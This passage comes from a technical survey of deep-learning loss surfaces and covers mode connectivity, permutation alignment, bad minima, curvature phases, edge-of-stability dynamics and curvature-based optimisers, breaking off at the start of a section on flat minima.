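Copies made later have less time to drift apart, which alone could explain the result. Frankle and colleagues therefore gave the copies a full-length training run from step k, with the learning-rate schedule restarted, and the results did not change for the two CIFAR-10 networks. On ImageNet, the evidence from training error is slightly weaker, because ResNet-50 became connected later by that measure and Inception-v3 did not become connected within the range they tested.

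The experiment measures how far training noise can move a network from a shared starting point. It reveals little about the distance between unrelated solutions. *Mode Connectivity Beyond Classifiers* (2026) notes that straight low-loss paths typically appear only between networks that share their early training or whose weights researchers have realigned.

### Reordering the hidden units

Hidden units have no natural order, so two runs may learn similar features and store them in different places. A fully connected network with three hidden layers of 512 units has about 10^3,498 possible orderings, each giving different weights that compute the same function. Rahim Entezari and colleagues conjectured in *The role of permutation invariance in linear mode connectivity of neural networks* (2021) that these orderings account for nearly all the barriers. The formal conjecture, which *REPAIR*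 (2022) reproduces, is that for sufficiently wide networks, a solution found by stochastic gradient descent belongs with high probability to a set in which any two members have almost no barrier on the straight line between them, once one has been suitably reordered.

*Git Re-Basin* (Ainsworth, Hayase and Srinivasa, 2022) gives three ways to search for the ordering. The first pairs units that respond alike to the same data. The second pairs units with similar weights and needs no data. It finds the best pairing for one layer while holding the others fixed, and cycles through the layers until nothing changes. Finding the best pairing for all layers at once is NP-hard, and no efficient method is known, so this procedure may stop at a poor answer. The third adjusts the ordering to reduce the loss at the midpoint of the line. It works best but takes the most computation.

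On MNIST, all three methods removed the barrier completely. On CIFAR-10, weight matching removed it for ResNets much wider than usual, but not for those of normal width. On ImageNet, matching lowered the barrier by 67%. The barriers were present early in training and disappeared gradually, so the conjecture describes trained networks, not the whole surface.

*Random initialisations performing above chance and how to find them* (2022) found no ordering that removed the barrier in narrow networks, and interprets this as a sign that the solutions differ by more than reordering. Ainsworth and colleagues, however, point out that networks of realistic width have too many orderings to search them all, so a failed search proves nothing and the conjecture is practically impossible to disprove. They also suspect that networks have redundancies beyond reordering. *Do We Really Need Permutations?* (2025)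 notes that a ResNet-20 needs about 32 times its normal width before reordering works, and suggests that the extra width may matter more than the reordering.

*Model Merging* (2026) attributes some of the barrier that remains after matching to mismatched activation statistics. If two units are uncorrelated and each has variance 1, their average has variance ½, so averaging weakens the signal in every layer. Correcting the signal strength at each point on the straight line between the two networks can lower the loss, but it also moves the weights off that line.

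Low barriers between pairs of networks are not enough to establish a single basin. *Simultaneous linear connectivity of neural networks modulo permutation* (2024) distinguishes a weak claim, that any two networks can be connected with a low barrier by reordering neurons specifically for that pair, from a strong claim, that a single ordering of each network's neurons connects it to all the others. The evidence up to 2024 supported only the weak claim. In tests with three networks, the barriers fell as width increased, so the strong claim may hold for wide networks.

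Linear networks are the clearest case in which reordering hidden units connects separate regions of minima. *Understanding Mode Connectivity via Parameter Space Symmetry* (2025) considers networks whose weight matrices are all invertible. The zero-loss weights of a two-layer network then form two separate pieces, one for each sign of the first matrix's determinant. Swapping two hidden units flips the sign, so any two minima can be connected by a zero-loss path after reordering the hidden units of one, if necessary. With only one hidden unit, there is nothing to swap, so the two branches of the valley ab = 1, where a and b are the network's weights, remain separate.

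### Transformers and language models

Transformers have many more redundancies than the networks above. For example, swapping the heads of an attention layer doesn't change the output, and neither does rotating the internal signal if every layer that reads or writes it is adjusted to match. *Generalized Linear Mode Connectivity for Transformers* (2025) extended the search for alignments to such changes, and *Scaling Linear Mode Connectivity and Merging to Billion Parameter Pretrained Transformers* (Li and Shen, 2026) applied this extended search to networks of up to several billion weights.

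Li and Shen used publicly available, independently trained models. They first aligned each pair by weight matching, which also fixed the order of units and attention heads. Then they trained the continuous changes, such as rotations, on both models at once. At each step they drew a random point on the line between the models, computed its loss, and adjusted the alignment to reduce that loss. The table gives the barriers for a vision transformer on ImageNet and for Pythia language models on WikiText, a collection of encyclopedia text.

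| Model | Original weights | Weight matching | Trained alignment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Vision transformer, large | 6.47 | 6.48 | 0.66 |
| Pythia, 14 million weights | 9.89 | 8.17 | 0.86 |
| Pythia, 160 million | 6.28 | 6.04 | 0.18 |
| Pythia, 410 million | 4.99 | 5.65 | 0.37 |
| Pythia, 1 billion | 4.60 | 4.75 | 0.23 |

Weight matching, which worked on wide ResNets, barely lowered the barriers here. The trained alignment removed most of each barrier, but some of it remains in every row. A barrier of 0.23 means that the worst network on the line has a perplexity about 26% higher than the networks at its ends. With the original weights, the worst network's perplexity is about 100 times higher.

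Each alignment leaves the function of both models unchanged, so training the alignment on the loss does not improve the endpoints. A rotation can be applied gradually without changing the loss, so a gradual rotation followed by the straight line is a curved low-loss path in the original weights. Reordering units and heads provides no such path because it is a jump.

The barrier stayed low for Pythia at 6.9 billion weights but was much higher for OLMo-7B, another open language model, so size alone does not explain the results. Li and Shen suggest that the difference may come from the training data, starting weights or course of training, but their experiments do not separate these. Their method also cannot align models with different architectures or vocabularies.

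*On Linear Mode Connectivity of Mixture-of-Experts Architectures* (2025) found straight low-loss paths between transformers that send each input to a few of several subnetworks, called experts. The experiments replaced one layer or all layers of a pretrained model with 2 to 16 experts, then fine-tuned three versions with different random experts. The paths appeared in every configuration but were less pronounced when only the last layer was replaced. Because all versions began from the same pretrained model, the result is closer to Frankle and colleagues' experiments, in which networks shared a starting point, than to a comparison of unrelated models. For unrelated models, according to *Optimizer-Induced Mode Connectivity* (2026), loss typically doesn't stay low along a straight line unless researchers account for symmetries.

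### Proofs that bad minima exist

None of these tests shows that every minimum is good, and some networks provably have bad local minima. The simplest case needs one ReLU unit. Let f(x) = a·ReLU(wx + b), trained on x = 1 with target 1, and set a = 1, w = 0 and b = −1. The unit receives −1 and outputs zero, so the loss is ½. After any small change in the weights, the unit still receives a negative number and the loss stays at ½, so this point is a local minimum, even though the best possible loss is zero. The gradient is exactly zero there, so gradient descent started at this point does not move. The Hessian is also exactly zero.

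Yet a path leads from this minimum to zero loss without the loss ever rising. First a falls to 0, then w changes to 1 and b to 0, and finally a rises back to 1. The loss stays at ½ during the first two steps and falls to zero during the third. A bad minimum can thus belong to a flat region that leads to lower loss, even though no derivative at the minimum reveals this.

Safran and Shamir (2018) gave less contrived examples in *Spurious Local Minima Are Common in Two-Layer ReLU Neural Networks*. They studied networks that add up the outputs of their ReLU units, with Gaussian inputs and squared error averaged over the whole distribution. The targets come from a network of the same size whose weight vectors are perpendicular and of equal length, so a perfect solution exists. They proved, with computer assistance, that for 6 to 20 units the surface also has local minima with positive loss. In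 their experiments, gradient descent often ended in one, and more often in larger networks. Adding a few units removed most of the problem, so the result does not carry over to networks with many more weights than they need.

*Sub-Optimal Local Minima Exist for Almost All Over-parameterized Neural Networks* (Ding, Li and Sun, 2019) proves that, for generic inputs and a broad class of activation functions, suboptimal local minima can exist however wide the network is, provided the last hidden layer has at least two units. The theorem does not show how much of weight space leads to such minima or whether training ever ends in one.

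These results look incompatible with a theorem by Quynh Nguyen, which Huang and Deng describe. For sufficiently wide networks with piecewise-linear activations, the set of weights with loss below any given level is connected. Yang and colleagues state the width condition as a hidden layer with more units than training examples, which means more than 50,000 units for CIFAR-10. The theorem rules out spurious valleys, which are regions from which every path to a global minimum goes uphill in loss. It does not rule out plateaus like that of the single ReLU unit, where gradient descent gets stuck even though a path leads out without raising the loss. Yang and colleagues also cite a two-layer network, constructed by Rohith Kuditipudi and colleagues, whose minima are not all connected even though it has more weights than necessary.

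A minimum can also be bad because it fits the training data but does poorly on new data. Liu, Papailiopoulos and Achlioptas (2020), in *Bad Global Minima Exist and SGD Can Reach Them*, constructed such minima for standard image classifiers by training a network first on random labels and then on the correct ones. Without explicit regularisation, such as weight decay and data augmentation, the network fitted the correct labels perfectly but generalised badly. With regularisation, starting on random labels did no harm. Under Nguyen's conditions, all the global minima of the training loss, including the bad ones, lie in one connected set, so a path of low training loss does not guarantee that the networks along it perform equally well on new data.

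### What a picture of the surface can contain

Two-dimensional slices, which seem to give the most direct view of global structure, can make connected minima look isolated. Garipov and colleagues plotted three planes through the same two trained ResNet-164 networks. The first plane also contained a third trained network, and each network sat in its own basin. The other two planes each contained the bend of a trained curve, and in them a valley of low loss joined the original two networks. The basins looked isolated in the first plane because of where it cut the surface. Petersen and Zech's textbook draws a two-dimensional section with a spurious valley, but in a real network a third direction could lead out of that valley.

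*A Deep Neural Network's Loss Surface Contains Every Low-dimensional Pattern* (Czarnecki, Osindero and colleagues, 2019) proves that any smooth low-dimensional pattern appears somewhere on the loss surface of any sufficiently deep and wide network, for every dataset. Changing a bias in the first layer has much the same effect as changing an extra input. Because a large network can compute almost any function of its inputs, some setting of the other weights makes its errors grow and shrink in any desired pattern as two such biases vary. The same surface therefore contains two-dimensional slices that look like a bowl, a maze or a drawing of a face. The theorem does not imply that such patterns are common near trained networks, but it does mean that a striking picture of one slice is evidence only about that slice. A claim about typical structure needs many slices chosen without regard to the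 result.

### Curvature and connectivity in the same networks

Yang and colleagues measured the Hessian, connectivity and similarity across thousands of networks, which makes their study the most direct test of whether local measures suffice. They varied what they call load, which is how demanding the data are for the network, by changing the network's width, the number of training examples and the share of wrong labels. They also varied what they call temperature, which is how noisy training is, by changing the batch size, the learning rate and weight decay. The main experiment used ResNet-18 networks of different widths on CIFAR-10, with different batch sizes, a constant learning rate and five runs for each combination.

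They computed three kinds of measure:

- **Curvature:** the largest eigenvalue and the trace of the Hessian (the sum of all its eigenvalues), on a batch of 200 examples.
- **Connectivity:** the average training error of two networks minus the error at the point on a trained Bézier curve between them that differs most from that average.
- **Similarity:** centred kernel alignment (CKA), a score up to 1 for how alike two networks' outputs are, computed on 640 blends of training images. Networks that fit the original images perfectly would look alike on them for trivial reasons.

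A negative connectivity score means a barrier, and a score near zero means a flat path. A positive score means that networks along the path are better than the two ends, so training had not reached the bottom. The results fell into four regions, or phases.

| Phase | Training loss | Curvature | Connectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| I | high | large | barrier |
| II | high | large | positive score |
| III | near zero | small | barrier |
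| IV | near zero | small | flat path |

Networks in phases III and IV had almost the same Hessian eigenvalues, but the narrower networks of phase III had barriers between them and the wider ones of phase IV did not. Test accuracy was also lower in phase III. The best accuracy came from the part of phase IV where separately trained networks also gave similar outputs.

In further experiments, making a larger share of the labels wrong barely changed the Hessian trace when the training loss was small, but it worsened both connectivity and similarity. With 10% wrong labels and narrow networks, accuracy was best in phases I and II, where the minima were sharp and the training loss was not near zero. More training data improved accuracy and similarity but increased Hessian values and worsened connectivity. Global connectivity, like curvature, is therefore not enough on its own to predict accuracy.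 In wide networks, very low weight decay made the trace extremely small, although weight decay is known to help accuracy.

The main pattern held for VGG networks, for the CIFAR-100 and SVHN image datasets, and with a learning rate that fell during training. But a six-layer transformer trained on 4,000 sentence pairs to translate German into English had barriers at every width up to an embedding dimension of 512. Li and Shen's low barriers are compatible with this result because their models had far more training data and they aligned each pair of models first.

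The researchers reduced each Hessian to two numbers, and a fuller description of the spectrum might separate phases III and IV. Even the full Hessian cannot settle connectivity in general, since constructed examples show that two networks can have the same Hessian at a minimum but differ in how their minima are connected. The connectivity score could also be wrong. A barrier may mean only that the search failed to find a low-loss path, although changing the search's learning rate and adding a second bend to the curve gave similar results. The researchers evaluated just five points on each curve, so they could also have missed a narrow barrier and counted a pair as connected.

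### Minima that training does not visit

A low-loss path between two networks shows what the loss is at weight settings far from both, which no number of derivatives at the two endpoints could reveal. Finding a path is also stronger evidence than failing to find one, because it rules out a high barrier between the networks, unless the loss rises sharply between the sampled points. By symmetry, reordering the hidden units in the same way along the whole path gives another path with the same losses, so one path in a wide network comes with an enormous number of copies. Each copy connects the same two networks with their hidden units reordered in the same way, so the copies do not by themselves connect a network to a reordered version of itself.

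Nearly all the endpoints came from standard training with random starting weights, and gradient descent also shaped the paths between them. Weight space contains other solutions. Ainsworth and colleagues constructed weights that no reordering can connect by a low-loss line, and conclude that linear connectivity comes from the training method, not the architecture. Liu and colleagues reached their poorly generalising minima only by starting from weights fitted to random labels, which ordinary training does not do. Draxler and colleagues sampled ten trained networks per architecture, so their conjecture of a single connected region is about solutions that training finds. Minima outside that sample could lie in the region or behind high barriers.

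## What does curvature tell an optimiser, and for how long?

The choice of learning rate depends on how much the slope will change over the next step, which the Hessian at the current weights measures. An engineer can make that choice without knowing whether a low-loss path joins two distant minima. The measurement is useful to an optimiser only while the curvature changes little.

### The largest stable step

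On a quadratic surface with its minimum at w*, the gradient at w is H(w − w*). One step of gradient descent with learning rate η therefore turns the displacement w − w* into (I − ηH)(w − w*). Along an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ, each step multiplies the displacement by 1 − ηλ. For positive λ, the displacement shrinks only if λ is below 2/η. Gradient descent is therefore stable on an upward-curving quadratic only if the sharpness, which is the largest eigenvalue, is below 2/η. With a learning rate of 0.1, the limit is 20.

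| Eigenvalue | Factor per step | What happens along that direction |
|---|---|---|
| 0.01 | 0.999 | the distance halves after about 690 steps |
| 2 | 0.8 | the weights approach smoothly |
| 10 | 0 | the weights arrive in one step |
| 15 | −0.5 | the weights overshoot, but land closer each time |
| 20 | −1 | the weights bounce between two points forever |
| 100 | −9 | the weights overshoot and land nine times further away |

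In the two-weight network f(x) = abx, the minimum (1, 1) has sharpness 2, so it attracts nearby weights at this learning rate. The minimum (10, 0.1) has sharpness of about 100 and does not. Training that starts at (10, 0.101) has an initial error, ab − 1, of 0.01. The next three errors are about −0.09, 0.81 and −7.3, and the weights then diverge.

This limit also makes flat directions train slowly, because the sharpest direction caps the learning rate for every direction. If the sharpness is 20 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weights need 500,000 steps to cover most of the distance along a direction that is a million times flatter.

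### Training at the limit

On this analysis, training should either keep the sharpness below 2/η or blow up. Jeremy Cohen and colleagues reported in 2021 that networks often do neither under full-batch gradient descent, which uses every training example at each step. *Rod Flow* (Regis and Chewi, 2026) describes the usual course of such a run. The sharpness climbs early in training, which researchers call progressive sharpening. When it reaches 2/η, the loss and the gradient spike several times. The sharpness then hovers around 2/η while the loss keeps falling over longer periods. Cohen and colleagues called this regime the edge of stability and found it across architectures, datasets and learning rates. According to Regis and Chewi, the initial climb in sharpness is still unexplained.

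Any explanation of this behaviour must involve how curvature changes from place to place, which the third derivatives describe. On a quadratic surface the Hessian is the same everywhere, so the sharpness can neither rise nor hover, and oscillations above the limit grow forever.

Berthier (2026), in *The Multiple Timescales of Gradient Descent on the Edge of Stability*, works with small surfaces that have this property. The simplest is

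L(x, y) = ½ y x² − εy

where ε is a small positive number. The line x = 0 is the floor of a valley that slopes gently down towards larger y, and the curvature across the valley is y. Gradient descent makes the updates

x ← (1 − ηy) x and y ← y + η(ε − x²/2)

While x is small, y rises and the valley narrows. Once y passes 2/η, x changes sign at every step and grows in magnitude. When x² exceeds 2ε, the second update becomes negative and y falls. Once y drops below 2/η, x shrinks again. The sharpness hovers around 2/η because oscillations across the valley push the weights back towards its wider part.

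A quadratic approximation at a point (0, y₀) on the valley floor replaces ½yx² with ½y₀x². It omits the cubic term ½(y − y₀)x², the only term that lets an oscillation in x affect y. Berthier adds two terms to the surface because, without them, the oscillations do not die down as they do in real networks, and a run that starts exactly on the floor never leaves it.

Alex Damian and colleagues had earlier identified this mechanism for general losses and called it self-stabilisation. Marion (2026), in *Edge Flow*, gives a short derivation. Suppose the weights alternate between w̄ + xu and w̄ − xu, where u is the sharpest direction. At the two ends, the Hessian's contributions to the gradient are equal and opposite, so they cancel in the average, which is

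∇L(w̄) + (x²/2) ∇S(w̄) + smaller terms

Here S is the sharpness. Gradient descent moves against this average gradient, so it drifts towards lower sharpness in addition to its usual descent, and it drifts faster when the oscillation is larger.

In the two-weight network, each step multiplies a² − b² by exactly 1 − η²e², where e is the error. On the valley floor the sharpness is √((a² − b²)² + 4), so every oscillation moves the weights towards a flatter part of the valley. With a learning rate of 0.1, a run that starts at (4.6, 0.25) is next to a minimum of sharpness 21.2, just over the limit. The error changes sign at every step and grows from 0.15 to 0.9 in size over 21 steps. It then decays, and the weights settle near (4.32, 0.23), where the sharpness is 18.7. The run that starts at (10, 0.101) is so far above the limit that it diverges before this drift can bring the sharpness below it.

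The sharpness does not rise again here because the valley floor is level. In a real network, progressive sharpening keeps pushing the weights back to the limit.

Oscillations can also stop growing when there is no flatter minimum to reach. Regis and Chewi analyse the function ½Sw² − ¼Qw⁴, whose curvature falls with distance from the minimum at zero. With S = 21, Q = 1 and a learning rate of 0.1, the minimum is too sharp for the weight to converge to it, but the weight settles into alternating between 1 and −1. The slope at 1 is 20, so a step of 0.1 × 20 = 2 takes the weight to −1.

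### Smooth equations for a zigzag path

Theorists often replace gradient descent with gradient flow, the differential equation dw/dt = −∇L(w), because smooth curves are easier to analyse. Gradient flow does not depend on the learning rate and does not oscillate, so it carries on past a sharpness of 2/η as if the limit did not exist. In 2024 Cohen, Damian and three colleagues proposed the central flow, which follows the average position w̄ of the oscillating weights:

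dw̄/dt = −η [∇L(w̄) + (σ²/2) ∇S(w̄)]

σ² is the mean squared size of the oscillation. It is zero while the sharpness is below 2/η. When the sharpness reaches 2/η, σ² takes the value that stops it from rising further, which is σ² = −2 ∇L·∇S / |∇S|². In Berthier's valley, this gives σ² = 2ε, the value at which the oscillation offsets the slope of the floor. The central flow is therefore gradient flow confined to the region where the sharpness is at most 2/η.

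If several eigenvalues reach the limit together, a covariance matrix replaces σ², and finding it means solving a small optimisation problem at every step.

The original derivation of the central flow was heuristic. Berthier derives it as a limit by writing the loss as g + εh, where g is a steep valley with a level floor and h is a gentle slope along it. As ε shrinks, three timescales separate. The weights jump across the valley at every step, the self-stabilising cycles take about 1/√ε steps, and the drift along the valley, which the central flow describes, takes about 1/ε steps. With ε = 0.0001, these are 1, 100 and 10,000 steps. Berthier calls the result a conjecture with strong support, because the method matches terms order by order without bounding the error. The method also assumes that the sharpness stays at or below the stability limit as ε shrinks. Berthier mentions artificial examples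 in which this assumption fails and so does the central flow's prediction.

Two rival models appeared in 2026, and they treat the oscillation differently.

| Model | How it represents the oscillation | What it averages away |
|---|---|---|
| Central flow | a covariance matrix that holds the sharpness at the limit | single steps and self-stabilising cycles |
| Rod flow | a rod between two consecutive positions, with its own equation for growing and shrinking | single steps |
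| Edge flow | a direction and a length; the length grows above the limit and shrinks below it | single steps |

Marion's edge flow, in its coarsest version, takes about three times as much compute as gradient descent, since each step needs two gradients and one Hessian-vector product. It reproduces the overshoot and damped oscillation of the sharpness when a run first reaches the limit of 2/η, whereas the central flow keeps the sharpness exactly at 2/η. In a small perceptron, Marion split each step of the centre into eight smaller ones, and the loss spikes that occur when the run first reaches the limit disappeared while self-stabilisation continued. The spikes may therefore come from taking a sharp turn in one large step.

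A second paper, *Unifying Central Flow, Rod Flow, and the Edge Coupling* (Regis and Chewi, 2026), compared the models on a perceptron, a convolutional network and a vision transformer, each with at most 157,000 weights and trained on 5,000 CIFAR-10 images with squared error. The flows started shortly before the sharpness reached the limit. Under gradient descent, all the new models stayed more than ten times closer to the centre of the oscillating weights than gradient flow did. On the perceptron and the convolutional network, a revised rod flow stayed three to four times closer than the next best model. On the transformer, the new models' errors were within a factor of two of one another. The error grew about tenfold when a second eigenvalue reached the limit and about twofold when a third did.

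Regis and Chewi also extended both flows to Adam. The relevant sharpness is then measured after Adam's rescaling, and its limit is 38/η instead of 2/η with the usual momentum of 0.9. The flows were 20 to 30 times closer to the centre than their oscillation-free counterpart on the perceptron and the transformer, but about six times closer on the convolutional network.

These models are tools for understanding. They take more computation than the optimisers they describe, and so far they apply only to full-batch training. They recompute the gradient and the curvature all along the path, so they do not predict it from a single Hessian.

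### How long a frozen approximation holds

In a complementary test, Meterez and colleagues froze an approximation of the loss at one point in training and measured how long it kept predicting the real run. They used the 150-million-weight language model whose spectra they also estimated. They saved a checkpoint after every 10% of training and continued from each for another 10% on the approximate loss, with the same optimiser state and learning-rate schedule. They then averaged the weights over the last 4% of tokens and measured the real network's loss with these averaged weights.

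They compared two approximations:

- **Prox** replaces the network's outputs with their linear approximation at the checkpoint, but keeps the cross-entropy loss.
- **Quad** also replaces the cross-entropy with its second-order expansion, so the loss becomes a quadratic with the fixed curvature matrix G.

Quad uses the Gauss-Newton matrix G instead of the Hessian because an optimiser could lower the loss without end on a quadratic with negative curvature. An approximation counts as holding for as long as its fall in loss since the checkpoint is within 10% of the real fall. The table shows how long each approximation held with batches of 64 sequences, as a percentage of the whole training run.

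| Checkpoint | Prox holds for | Quad holds for |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 20% | 0.0% | 0.3% |
| 30% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| 40% | 0.3% | 0.0% |
| 50% | 1.0% | 0.0% |
| 60% | 1.9% | 0.3% |
| 70% | 3.5% | 1.9% |
| 80% | 7.1% | 5.2% |
| 90% | 10.0% | 8.4% |
| 100% | 9.4% | 9.4% |

No training remains after 100%, so the labels probably mark the end of each window, although the paper calls them starting checkpoints. The largest possible entry is 10%, which is about 4,600 updates at this batch size.

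Early in training, both approximations fail almost immediately. In the middle, prox lasts longer than quad. Prox fails only when the outputs stop being linear in the weights, whereas quad can also fail because the curvature of the cross-entropy changes as the predictions change. Near the end of training, both hold for most of the window. Results were similar for batch sizes of 1 and 1,024, except that quad held for only 5.8% of the last window at 1,024.

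Part of the late success may come from the learning-rate schedule, which lowers the rate to a tenth of its peak. Smaller steps keep the weights closer to the checkpoint, where a Taylor expansion is more accurate. When Meterez and colleagues kept the learning rate constant and averaged the weights instead, the approximations tracked the real loss very poorly, and they suspect the edge of stability is involved. The 5–10% windows therefore depend on the schedule as well as the network's loss surface.

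### Two ways to lose stability

Most training uses small batches, and then the curvature at each step differs from the average. A one-weight model shows how this changes the limit. Suppose each batch of B examples gives a curvature with mean λ and variance v/B. One step multiplies the expected squared distance from the minimum by (1 − ηλ)² + η²v/B. The gradient noise adds a further amount that decides how widely the weights scatter, but not whether they diverge. The multiplier is below 1 when

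η < 2λ / (λ² + v/B)

With λ = 1 and v = 100, the limit is about 0.02 for batches of 1, 0.18 for batches of 10 and 1.8 for batches of 1,000. It is nearly proportional to batch size for small batches and approaches 2/λ for very large ones.

Meterez and colleagues looked for both regimes by starting runs from their checkpoints, using the quad approximation with Adam's rescaling frozen. They multiplied the learning rate and the batch size by ¼, ½, 1, 2 and 4, although they could only increase a batch size of 1. They ran each combination with ten different data orders, each for up to 10% of the training tokens, and counted a run as diverged when its loss reached 100.

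The boundary between stable and unstable runs had the shape the theory predicts. With batches of 1 and 64, doubling the learning rate destabilised training as much as halving the batch. With batches of 1,024, only the learning rate mattered. Runs at the original settings sometimes diverged, but runs at half the original learning rate never did. Training therefore never exceeded the stability limit by more than a factor of two, and it mostly stayed within a factor of two of the limit on either side.

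This result excludes the 1% of sequences with the most extreme curvature after Adam's rescaling, which Meterez and colleagues removed because nearly every combination otherwise diverged after a single spike. They trace the spikes to rare tokens and rarely active neurons. The formula for the expected squared distance is also too pessimistic for some runs. In their example, each step multiplies the weight by either 0 or −2, with equal probability. The expected square doubles at every step, yet the weight almost certainly reaches 0 and stays there. In the experiments, halving both the learning rate and the batch size made some stable settings unstable, which contradicts a rule based on expected squares.

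In *Does LLM Pre-Training Typically Occur at the Edge of Stability?*, Cai, Huang and colleagues (2026) examined more than 3,000 checkpoints from over 100 training runs of language models with 43 million to 787 million weights. At each checkpoint, they simulated training on a local quadratic approximation of the loss at a range of learning rates and found the lowest rate at which the weights diverged. At many checkpoints, this critical rate was close to the one in use, which agrees with the grid of Meterez and colleagues. Runs with too high a learning rate went well beyond the edge of stability. At a peak rate of 0.04, the critical rate was on average about a tenth of the actual rate, and the final loss was worse.

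Lowering the learning rate moved runs away from the edge. After a modest cut, the critical rate could fall back towards the new learning rate and return the run to the edge, but after a large enough cut it stayed well above the learning rate for the rest of training.

The two groups disagree about small batches. Cai and colleagues found that the edge of stability disappears below a certain batch size, which varies with the dataset. Meterez and colleagues, responding to an earlier version of that paper, point out that its simulations lasted at most 50 steps. At a batch size of 256 with sequences of 1,024 tokens, 50 steps cover about 13 million tokens, compared with 300 million in their own runs. Instabilities caused by noise may take more than 50 steps to appear. The longer runs are a better test for these instabilities, but they cover only one model at one size and leave out the sequences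 most likely to cause trouble.

Cai and colleagues also had to handle negative curvature, because their quadratic keeps the full Hessian. Along a direction with eigenvalue −μ, each step at learning rate η multiplies the displacement by 1 + ημ, so the quadratic diverges however small η is. After the warm-up phase of training, the most negative eigenvalue was at most a tenth as large as the most positive one. For plain gradient descent at the edge of stability, a ratio of one tenth means growth of 20% per step, or about 9,000-fold in 50 steps, which is enough to ruin a forecast. The real runs stayed stable, so either the downward curvature fades along those directions or the directions change as the weights move. To study the learning-rate limit separately, Cai and colleagues added a parabola that raises the negative eigenvalues to zero.

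Different optimiser settings may explain why Meterez and colleagues measured much larger negative eigenvalues after Adam's rescaling than Cai and colleagues did. Cai and colleagues used weight decay and averaged Adam's squared gradients over only about 20 steps, whereas Meterez and colleagues used no weight decay and averaged over the last 1% of tokens.

### Dividing by the curvature

An optimiser can use curvature to scale its step in each direction, as well as to limit its learning rate. On an upward-curving quadratic, Newton's method replaces w with w − H⁻¹∇L and reaches the minimum in one step. It divides the gradient along each eigenvector by the corresponding eigenvalue, so for the same gradient it takes longer steps in flat directions than in sharp ones. If the eigenvalue is negative, the division reverses the step and sends the weights towards the saddle. Dividing by a tiny eigenvalue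 amplifies gradient noise, so noise of 0.001 along a direction with curvature 0.0001 moves the weights by 10.

Practical methods therefore use a matrix C without negative eigenvalues, such as G, and add the damping δ to every eigenvalue before dividing. With δ = 0.01, one full step covers 99% of the distance to the minimum along a direction with eigenvalue 1, 50% if the eigenvalue is 0.01, and 1% if it is 0.0001. With this damping, the noise in the example above moves the weights by only 0.1. Along directions much flatter than δ, the method behaves like ordinary gradient descent with the learning rate divided by δ. Most Hessian eigenvalues are close to zero, so the choice of δ affects nearly every direction in weight space.

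Damping also lets Baskerville and colleagues treat the damped inverse as nearly a fixed matrix. The local law they assume concerns the resolvent (C − zI)⁻¹, which equals the damped inverse at z = −δ. Since C has no negative eigenvalues, that point is at least δ away from every eigenvalue, and the law becomes more accurate as the distance grows.

They extended the argument to a diagonal matrix that holds the eigenvalues of C, as a step towards diagonal methods such as Adam. The error in each entry of the inverse is roughly 1/(N^(2/3)δ²) or less, where N is the number of weights. With ten million weights and δ = 0.001, this is about 2% of the largest possible entry. With δ = 10⁻⁸, the bound is over 2,000 times that entry, which is too loose to be useful. The extension also fits Adam imperfectly. Adam keeps one number per weight, and these numbers can match the eigenvalues only if each eigenvector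 lies mostly along a single weight, whereas the random-matrix picture predicts eigenvectors spread over all the weights.

The full curvature matrix of a large network is too large to store or invert, so many methods keep only part of it. A block-diagonal approximation treats each layer separately and sets the curvature between layers to zero. K-FAC, an optimiser, makes this approximation and then simplifies each block further. GPTQ, a method for storing language models with coarsely rounded weights, similarly works on small blocks.

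Granziol and Juarev tested the approximation on two language models. They drew a random vector v and computed Hv. For each layer, they set v to zero outside that layer, multiplied the resulting vector by H, and compared the two results within the layer. If H had no terms linking different layers, the two results would be identical, with a relative error of 0 and a cosine similarity of 1.

| Model | Layers | Relative error | Cosine similarity |
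|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, 0.6 billion weights, encyclopedia text | 28 | 0.94 | 0.31 |
| DeepSeek coder, 1.3 billion weights, fine-tuned on code | 24 | 1.21 | 0.004 |

The Hessians of both models are far from block-diagonal. The first model's similarity of 0.31 means that a layer's own block supplies only about a tenth of the squared length of the product. If all 28 layers contributed equally, the share would be about a twenty-eighth, so a layer affects its own gradient more than the average other layer does, but the other layers together have a much larger effect.

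The second result is harder to interpret. The differences between the products were about twenty times smaller than for the first model, and restricting v to one layer makes the finite-difference step about five times shorter, which magnifies rounding error. Two products made up mostly of rounding error would also have a similarity near zero and a relative error above one. But rounding error doesn't explain the whole result, because the similarity was much higher in the last layer.

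The test also used the full Hessian, whereas K-FAC approximates the Fisher matrix, which equals G for a classifier trained with cross-entropy. The residual term R can add a great deal of curvature between layers, so K-FAC may not be designed to capture some of the missing curvature. A poor approximation of Hv does not show that the optimiser trains slowly, but it does show that anyone who needs the true Hessian, for example to estimate how one training example influenced a model, cannot assume that the layers are independent.

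### Where the guidance stops

Meterez and colleagues suggest thinking of pretraining as a sequence of local quadratic problems, each with its own curvature. Solving one moves the weights to a point where the curvature has to be measured again. The experiments support this for late training under a falling learning rate, where each quadratic can stay useful for up to a tenth of the run. Early in training, that period is so short that the quadratic is useful for little beyond limiting the optimiser's next steps.

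Loss surfaces with the same curvature at a minimum can have different global structure. The two-unit network and the one-unit network with two idle weights have the same Hessian at (1, 1, 0, 0). Near that minimum, the same learning rates are therefore stable in both, and Newton's method takes the same steps to second order, but only the network with idle weights has a barrier in its valley.

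## Does a flatter minimum generalise better?

A network's generalisation gap is the amount by which its error on examples outside the training set (the test error) exceeds its training error. Many researchers have proposed that the Hessian at the end of training predicts this gap, because new data should raise the loss less at a flat minimum than at a sharp one.

### Two arguments for flatness

Sepp Hochreiter and Jürgen Schmidhuber defined a flat minimum in *Flat Minima* (1997) as a large connected region of weight space where the error stays roughly constant. If a rise of τ in the loss is acceptable, the weights can be off by √(2τ/λ) along a direction with curvature λ. A direction that curves 100 times more strongly needs ten times the precision, or about 3.3 more bits. According to the minimum description length principle, a model that takes fewer bits to describe generalises better. Hochreiter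 and Schmidhuber's training algorithm therefore searched for weights that fit the data without needing much precision.

Another argument treats the test loss as a slightly shifted copy of the training loss. If the shift moves the minimum a distance s along a direction with curvature λ, the test loss at the trained weights is ½λs² higher than the training loss. For s = 0.1, the difference is 0.01 when λ is 2 and 0.5 when λ is 100. This assumes that the surface shifts by the same distance at flat and sharp minima.

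### Small and large batches

Keskar, Nocedal and colleagues (2016), in *On Large-Batch Training for Deep Learning*, applied the idea to modern networks. They trained six classifiers with Adam, using batches of either 256 examples or a tenth of the training set, from five random starts each. They measured sharpness by searching a small box around the trained weights for the highest loss and reporting how far it rose above the trained loss L, as a percentage of 1 + L.

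| Network and data | Test accuracy: small, large batch | Sharpness: small, large batch |
|---|---|---|
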